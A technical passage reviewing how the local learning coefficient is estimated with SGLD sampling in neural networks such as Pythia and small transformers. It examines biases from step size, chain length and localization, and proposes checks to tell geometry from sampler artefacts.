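*Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports estimates for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its chains used preconditioned SGLD with γ = 300 and nβ = 30, and ran for 200 steps in models with fewer than a billion parameters and 100 steps in larger ones. The paper lists its own estimates among the problems with current practice, because they are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters.

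At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 3.3 nats. If a model with a loss of 2.5 nats fell to chance, the estimate would be about 250. Estimates in the hundreds therefore imply that these chains also left the region where the model still predicts well, and often came close to chance. The confound with the model's own loss could apply here too, since most of the estimates rise smoothly during training.

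The step size also falls as the models grow, from 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻⁶. Ignoring preconditioning, which changes the effective step for each parameter, the total running time εT is 0.2 for the smallest model and 0.0003 for the largest. The Gaussian term would then limit the chain in the smallest model, and running time would limit it in the largest. This is only a rough guide, but it could help explain why the estimates grow so little with model size.

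The paper's main check compares the LLC estimates with a measurement from quantization, which stores each weight using a limited set of values. The measurement is the smallest number of values that keeps the loss within 0.5 nats of the original. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the LLC estimate, with an R² of at least 0.98. The check is valuable because the quantization measurement doesn't depend on SGLD. But both quantities increase during training, and any two quantities that rise smoothly together can give a high R².

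Another of its tests, which added noise to the weights, bears directly on the role of weight size. When the noise was proportional to each weight, models with higher estimates generally tolerated less of it, as expected. When the noise had the same absolute size everywhere, the relation was more complicated, and the researchers suggest this is because the weights changed size during training.

Other studies use the samples to compute susceptibilities, which measure how part of a model would respond to a small change in the training data. Each susceptibility is calculated from the covariance between two losses over the sampled parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters, half of which matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model. Its chains ran for about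 5,500 steps, far longer than those of Ji and colleagues. But with γ = 300 and nβ = 3, the loss would constrain a direction as strongly as the Gaussian term only if the curvature in that direction were about 100, if we ignore preconditioning.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores answers for use in training other models. To reduce its preference for long and heavily formatted answers, they reweighted the training data according to the susceptibilities and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test pairs where style favours the wrong answer, and fell by 14.0 points where style favours the right one.

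These chains used plain SGLD with γ = 50,000, which limits the spread to about 0.0045 per weight. The successful retraining shows that the susceptibilities contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the chains sampled a posterior shaped by the loss. If the samples came from the Gaussian alone, the covariance between two losses f and g would be approximately

∇f · ∇g / γ.

This quantity is large when a small change to the model's weights that improves one loss also improves the other, so it is already a sensible guide to which training examples to reweight. A chain whose steps did not depend on the loss at all could therefore have produced useful example weights for retraining.

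Researchers usually choose the settings for such chains by looking at plots of the loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) names visual inspection of these plots as its main check that sampling is stable and has converged. Inspection would have shown that the main sweep in Pythia-1B had not converged, since the loss was still rising in nine traces out of ten. But a strongly localized chain would look converged, because its loss quickly settles at a level set almost entirely by the Gaussian term.

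## When can estimates be compared, and which checks show what they reflect?

Most papers that estimate the LLC compare estimates with one another and attach little meaning to their absolute size. If every estimate is too low by the same amount, the differences are still right, and if every estimate is too low by the same factor, the order and the ratios are. The usual defence of these comparisons relies on the bias being constant in one of these ways. But the bias depends on how the curvatures of the loss are spread, and training changes that spread, so two checkpoints measured with identical settings can have different biases.

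### How identical settings can give the wrong order

Take three checkpoints with quadratic losses, each at an exact minimum, and use the earlier settings nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Any further directions are flat. The expected estimates at the last step are:

| Checkpoint | Constrained directions | LLC | Perfect sampling | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of curvature 1, 100 of curvature 0.01 | 100 | 95.4 | 54.8 | 80.4 |
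| B | 100 of curvature 1, 100 of curvature 0.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 81.6 | 99.6 |
| C | 100 of curvature 1, 60 of curvature 0.1 | 80 | 79.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 |

A and B have the same number of constrained directions, and perfect sampling would give estimates within 5% of each other. But after 1,000 steps, B's estimate is 49% higher because its shallower directions are 64% relaxed, while A's are only 10% relaxed. If training moved the network from A to B, a plot of λ̂ would falsely show a large increase in complexity.

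C has 40 fewer constrained directions than A, yet its estimate after 1,000 steps is 26% higher. The estimates are not in the right order until shortly before step 10,000.

For a quadratic loss and a stable chain, a direction's contribution to the estimate always grows with its curvature. If the curvatures at two checkpoints are ranked from largest to smallest, and each one at the first checkpoint is at least as large as the one of the same rank at the second, then the first checkpoint's LLC and estimate are both at least as large as the second's, however short the chain. B and A meet this condition, as do B and C. Their estimates can still differ where their LLCs are equal, but they can't reverse the order of the LLCs.

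The order of the estimates can reverse only if the spectra cross, as those of A and C do, with one checkpoint having fewer but steeper directions than the other. Training can cause this by sharpening some directions while flattening others. The order is also reliable if both spectra have a wide gap and the chain has settled in every direction above that gap, as in the deep linear networks.

If we don't have the spectra, we can repeat the comparison with a much longer chain and check whether the order stays the same. A small change in length is a weak test. In Pythia-1B, averaging over only the last 60 steps barely changed the ranking of components, but this raises the average step number by a factor of only 1.62. Lengthening the chains in the example by that factor would still leave A and C in the wrong order.

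### Three studies that rely on relative values

Finding the boundaries between stages of training does not require λ̂ to have the right scale. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracked λ̂ through the training of two transformers: a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, listed in the earlier table of settings, and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. The study smoothed the curve of λ̂ and placed a boundary wherever it was nearly level with respect to the logarithm of training time. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor would not move these boundaries, nor would any smooth, increasing distortion of the scale.

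For the language model, this gave five stages, which Hoogland and colleagues compared with other measurements. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases. It then developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Runs with other random seeds had similar stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after they had found the boundaries, which makes coincidental matches more likely. But the changes in the heads are visible without any sampling, so the network itself did change.

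A fall in the checkpoint's own loss can raise λ̂ by itself, as it probably did in Pythia-1B. The regression model provides a stronger argument that changes in λ̂ don't only reflect changes in that loss. In its third and fourth stages λ̂ fell while, according to Carroll and colleagues, the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs stayed roughly the same. Many of its normalization-layer weights shrank towards zero in the same period. As such a weight shrinks, the loss becomes shallower in the other weights that act through it, so an estimate at finite scale should fall. The exact LLC would change only if the weight reached zero.

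Hoogland and colleagues also found that summary statistics of the Hessian did not show these boundaries clearly in the regression model, so the estimates there must contain some information beyond total curvature.

In calibration, the estimates were stable through training only when γ, the strength of the Gaussian term, was large enough. For the two-layer language model, γ = 100 and ε = 0.001, so even a flat direction is 95% relaxed after about 30 of the 200 steps. Incomplete relaxation therefore can't explain the stages in that model. Localization could still explain them, because λ̂ rises whenever directions that already contribute to it become steeper relative to γ/nβ.

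The earlier study of attention heads, which used γ = 200 and nβ = 30, compares heads within one network and follows each head through training. All the heads have the same number of parameters and the same sampler settings, which removes two obvious sources of bias. Researchers can also check a head's role by looking at what it attends to and how the model gets worse when they remove it. But the strong Gaussian term makes shallow directions contribute little to the estimate, so two heads with the same number of constrained directions can still get different estimates. Differences in the size of their weights can also affect the comparison, as they did in Pythia-1B.

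### A small drift can hide a large shortfall

Carroll and colleagues used LLC estimates to explain why some transformers learn a general method and then abandon it. Their 2.65-million-parameter transformers predicted outputs from examples generated by one of M fixed regression tasks. For M between 16 and 128, the transformers first approached ridge regression, which works on any task, and later specialized in their M training tasks. They proposed that the specialized solution has a lower loss but a higher LLC, so training reaches the simpler, general solution first.

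The transition doesn't depend on SGLD. Loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose. The distance between each network's predictions and those of the two ideal methods showed the same change, as did a principal component analysis of the predictions over training. The claim about complexity, however, depends on SGLD. Among networks that ended up specialized, λ̂ increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase appeared. It stopped increasing above M = 32, which surprised the researchers.

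To choose the settings, they varied ε and nβ on a few checkpoints and looked for a range of step sizes where λ̂ stayed level. Within that range they took the largest nβ they could, then the largest ε. This test is sensible because, with the number of steps fixed, a larger ε increases both step-size inflation and relaxation, so the two effects can't cancel to keep λ̂ level. But λ̂ also stays level whenever the steep directions have settled and the shallow ones have hardly begun to contribute.

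The convergence checks have the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues compared the average rise in loss over the first tenth of the steps recorded after burn-in with the average over the last half. The two differed by less than 1% of the overall average at 16 of 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard test, indicated that most chains were far from converged, but Carroll and colleagues disregarded this result because the test reacts to trends too small to matter in practice.

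The recorded steps run from 2,500 to 4,000, and a freely spreading quadratic direction contributes in proportion to the step number, so a 1% drift means that such directions supply about 3% of the estimate. If their curvature is 0.001, each has reached only about 0.65% of its equilibrium contribution at these settings. At equilibrium they would contribute about 150 times as much, making the whole estimate nearly six times as large. There is no evidence that these networks have that many shallow directions, but the drift test can't rule them out.

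The least converged chains were at the final checkpoints of the runs with small M, where the LLC is predicted to be low. If the loss was still rising when these chains ended, their LLC estimates were too low, which would exaggerate the predicted trend. Running longer chains at these few checkpoints would show whether this happened.

### Settings that do not transfer

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* repeatedly estimated the local learning coefficient of one trained network, changing only the sampler settings. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relationship with γ at each of several step sizes. The paper concludes that comparisons are meaningful only if the settings stay constant, and that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult.

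For one of the networks in the paper, with arithmetic modulo 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the theoretical LLC is ½ · 1,024 · 158 = 80,896. At the standard setting of nβ = 30, an estimate this high would require the loss to rise by about 2,700. A network that outputs zero for every input has a loss of at most 1, so the chains could produce the theoretical value only by moving to networks whose loss is thousands of times higher.

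The same experiments nevertheless give some evidence that relative comparisons can be informative. The network first memorized its training examples and much later learned the general rule, a delayed improvement called grokking. Until it learned the rule, λ̂ and an estimate of the trace of the Hessian rose and fell together. Afterwards λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise, on average over 100 random seeds. If the chains had been so short or so strongly localized that they measured only the trace, λ̂ would have risen too. The paper suggests that continued training simplified the network while sharpening its remaining directions, which is how spectra cross.

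Shirodkar found that settings may fail completely on another model. With settings locked in advance, chains on a small transformer with GELU activations gave an estimate of 157 ± 57. Their R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1, was 1.30. After a search over a 5 × 5 grid of settings, chains on a transformer with squared-ReLU activations gave an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 and an R̂ of 0.99. The disagreement among the chains with locked settings is clearer evidence of failure than the gap of about 40 between the estimates. That gap is not necessarily an error caused by the settings, because the two results may come from different networks.

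In a wider comparison of 18 checkpoints, Shirodkar found no single configuration that gave positive, converged estimates for all of them, and therefore tuned the step size and γ separately for each. Even then, only 11 converged. Separate tuning also makes the estimates harder to compare, because the search included γ = 10 and γ = 100, and this choice alone can change a shallow direction's contribution by a factor of ten. The converged estimates ranged from 42 to 151, and differences in γ could produce a range that wide by themselves.

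We can follow both papers' advice, one to fix the settings and the other to tune them, if we treat the settings separately. The inverse temperature and γ determine which distribution the chain is meant to sample, so they should be the same for every checkpoint in a comparison. The step size and the number of steps determine how well the chain samples that distribution, and they can differ. In the example, 50,000 steps at A and 10,000 at B would give 95.3 and 99.6, both close to their perfect-sampling values, whereas 1,000 steps at each gives 54.8 and 81.6. In a large network, the necessary chains may be too long to run, but using the same number of steps at every checkpoint still wouldn't make the comparison fair.

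Another check is to compare the estimate for a whole network with estimates for its parts. For the squared-ReLU transformer, the estimate restricted to one MLP block was 147 ± 2, higher than the 116.7 for the whole model. With identical settings and full gradients, a part can't have a higher estimate than the whole at a minimum of a quadratic loss, because holding some parameters fixed can't increase the k-th largest curvature for any k. So the two estimates used different settings, or the checkpoint still had a slope, or higher-order terms mattered. This check requires no further sampling if estimates for the model and its parts already exist.

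### Checks that tell the explanations apart

The table's second column gives the expected result if the loss shapes the localized posterior and λ̂ is close to the average over that posterior. The third column gives the expected result if noise, step size, running time or the Gaussian term determines λ̂.

| Check | If the estimate reflects the geometry | If it reflects the chain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
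| Replay the noise without the loss gradient | the loss rises much further | the loss rises by about the same amount | one more run, without loss gradients |
| Reduce ε with εT fixed | no change | the estimate falls as step-size inflation disappears | ten times the steps for a tenth of the step size |
| Lengthen the chain | the estimate levels off | the estimate keeps rising | in proportion to the length |
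| Raise nβ | a plateau, or a slow rise as more directions count | a rise in proportion to nβ while ε stays fixed | smaller steps and longer chains |
| Vary γ | a plateau, or a gradual change that follows the spectrum | proportional to 1/γ if only the Gaussian matters, no change if running time is the limit | one run for each value |
| Compare with the curvature formula | agreement with the perfect-sampling value | agreement only after including the step-size and relaxation factors | many products of the Hessian with a vector |
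| Apply a Metropolis correction | no change | a different estimate, or very few accepted moves | the loss on the full dataset at every step |
| Use a model with a known answer | correct at settings chosen in advance | correct only at settings tuned to the answer | cheap, if such a model resembles the real one |

Checkpoint A shows what these checks can miss, since its estimate after 1,000 steps is 45% below its LLC.

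**Replaying the noise** without the loss gradient would give an estimate of about 500 at A, instead of 54.8. The gradient clearly controls the chain, so A passes, but nearly all of the difference comes from the 100 steep directions. The check detects complete failure, as it did in Pythia-1B, but doesn't show whether the chain has relaxed in most directions. Comparing losses is better than comparing distances, because in a network with millions of flat directions, the chain would travel nearly the same distance with and without the gradient even if the sampling were perfect.

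Reducing the step size to ε = 10⁻⁶ and running 10,000 steps barely changes A's estimate, which is 54.7, because the running time stays the same. This check therefore can't detect whether the chain has run long enough.

**Lengthening the chain** exposes the problem at A, where ten times as many steps raise the estimate from 54.8 to 80.4. But a longer chain can still stop on a plateau that ends later, as the calculation for the regression transformers showed. A trace can also level off because the sampled networks already predict at chance level. We can check for this by comparing the average rise in loss, λ̂/(nβ), with the difference in loss between the trained model and random guessing.

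A second chain, started from a random draw from the localizing Gaussian instead of from w*, is often more informative than one very long chain. Its loss begins too high and falls. At A this chain would give about 505 after 1,000 steps. The true average of 95.4 lies between 54.8 and 505, and the width of that interval shows how little the shallow directions have relaxed. In a large network such a draw could fall outside the basin, so the starting spread would have to be smaller, and the two chains might then no longer bracket the true average.

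**Varying the temperature.** A plateau in nβ is supposed to be the signature of the LLC, but slow relaxation can produce one too. Raising nβ requires a proportionally smaller step size. When γ is small, each direction then needs the same number of steps as before, so a chain of fixed length relaxes by the same amount at every temperature. At A, the results are:

| nβ | ε | Estimate after 1,000 steps | Perfect sampling |
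|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 54.8 | 95.4 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 54.9 | 99.5 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 54.9 | 99.9 |

The estimate is almost constant over a hundredfold change in temperature, but it is still 45% too low. A plateau in nβ is good evidence only if it also persists with longer chains at each temperature.

A missing plateau doesn't prove that the chain has failed. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* describes nβ as controlling resolution. The paper breaks the statistics of text into patterns of different strength, called modes, and compares two chains with the same noise. One uses the real data distribution and the other a distribution without the weak patterns. The paper proves that if removing these patterns barely changes the loss or its gradient, the difference between the two estimates is bounded. The theorem covers chains of finite length, so it doesn't assume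 equilibrium. A higher nβ loosens the bound, and weaker patterns can then start to affect the estimate, which would be a real change in what the chain measures.

The theorem assumes strong localization. It requires nβ times the largest rate of change of the gradient to be less than γ, so every curvature must be below γ/(nβ). By the formula for a quadratic loss, each direction would then contribute less than ¼ at equilibrium, so the proof applies where the Gaussian has more influence than the loss in every direction. For the paper's Pythia-6.9B settings, nβ = 10 and γ = 300, every curvature must be below 30.

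**Varying γ.** If the estimate doesn't change with γ, the chain may simply have ended early, so this check is informative only when γ is above about 1/(εT). At the standard settings of the grokking experiments, this threshold is about 14 and γ is 5, so small changes in γ should have little effect. At larger values of γ, a slope of −1 on a log-log plot of the estimate against γ indicates that only the Gaussian limits the samples, while a shallower slope reflects how the curvatures are spread.

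**Measuring the spectrum.** We can use the curvature formula to separate all three errors by calculating the expected estimate with and without each factor. Measuring every curvature is impossible in a large network, but there are approximations that need less compute. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* estimated the trace of the Hessian H by averaging vᵀHv over 100 random vectors v. The trace alone is enough only when the estimate is proportional to it.

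Shirodkar approximated the whole curvature spectrum of each block with K-FAC, a method that builds a layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices. This takes one forward and one backward pass per block. Across seven networks, each trained with a different optimizer, the effective number of constrained directions from this spectrum had a rank correlation with the SGLD estimates of 0.82 for MLP blocks and 0.79 for attention blocks. A plain count of nonzero directions reached only 0.29. These results support the view that SGLD weights directions by their curvature. But with only seven networks, chance would produce a correlation of 0.79 or stronger about one time in twenty. The absolute values also disagreed widely. For one network's MLP block, SGLD gave 756 and the spectrum gave 65.

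Agreement with the formula is also limited evidence. The formula does not account for quartic directions or valleys whose steepness changes along their length, so a chain that handles these correctly should give a different estimate. Where the two agree, the estimate can already be calculated from the curvatures, so sampling adds little.

**Correcting for finite steps.** A Metropolis test doesn't correct for stopping early. At A it would accept nearly every move and leave the estimate at about 55. Running several chains and checking R̂ doesn't solve this problem if they all start at w*, because they can agree closely when they have all stopped early by the same amount. R̂ is a much better test when the starting points are spread out.

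The spectra of deep linear networks have a gap that language models may lack. A closer control is a quadratic loss with the curvatures measured at the language model's own checkpoint. The LLC of this loss is known: it is half the number of positive curvatures. We can run SGLD on it with the same nβ, γ, ε and T as in the real experiment. If the chain misses the known LLC, there is no reason to trust it on the network. If it recovers that value and the network's estimate still differs, the difference must come from something the quadratic loss leaves out, such as a remaining slope, minibatch noise or higher-order terms.
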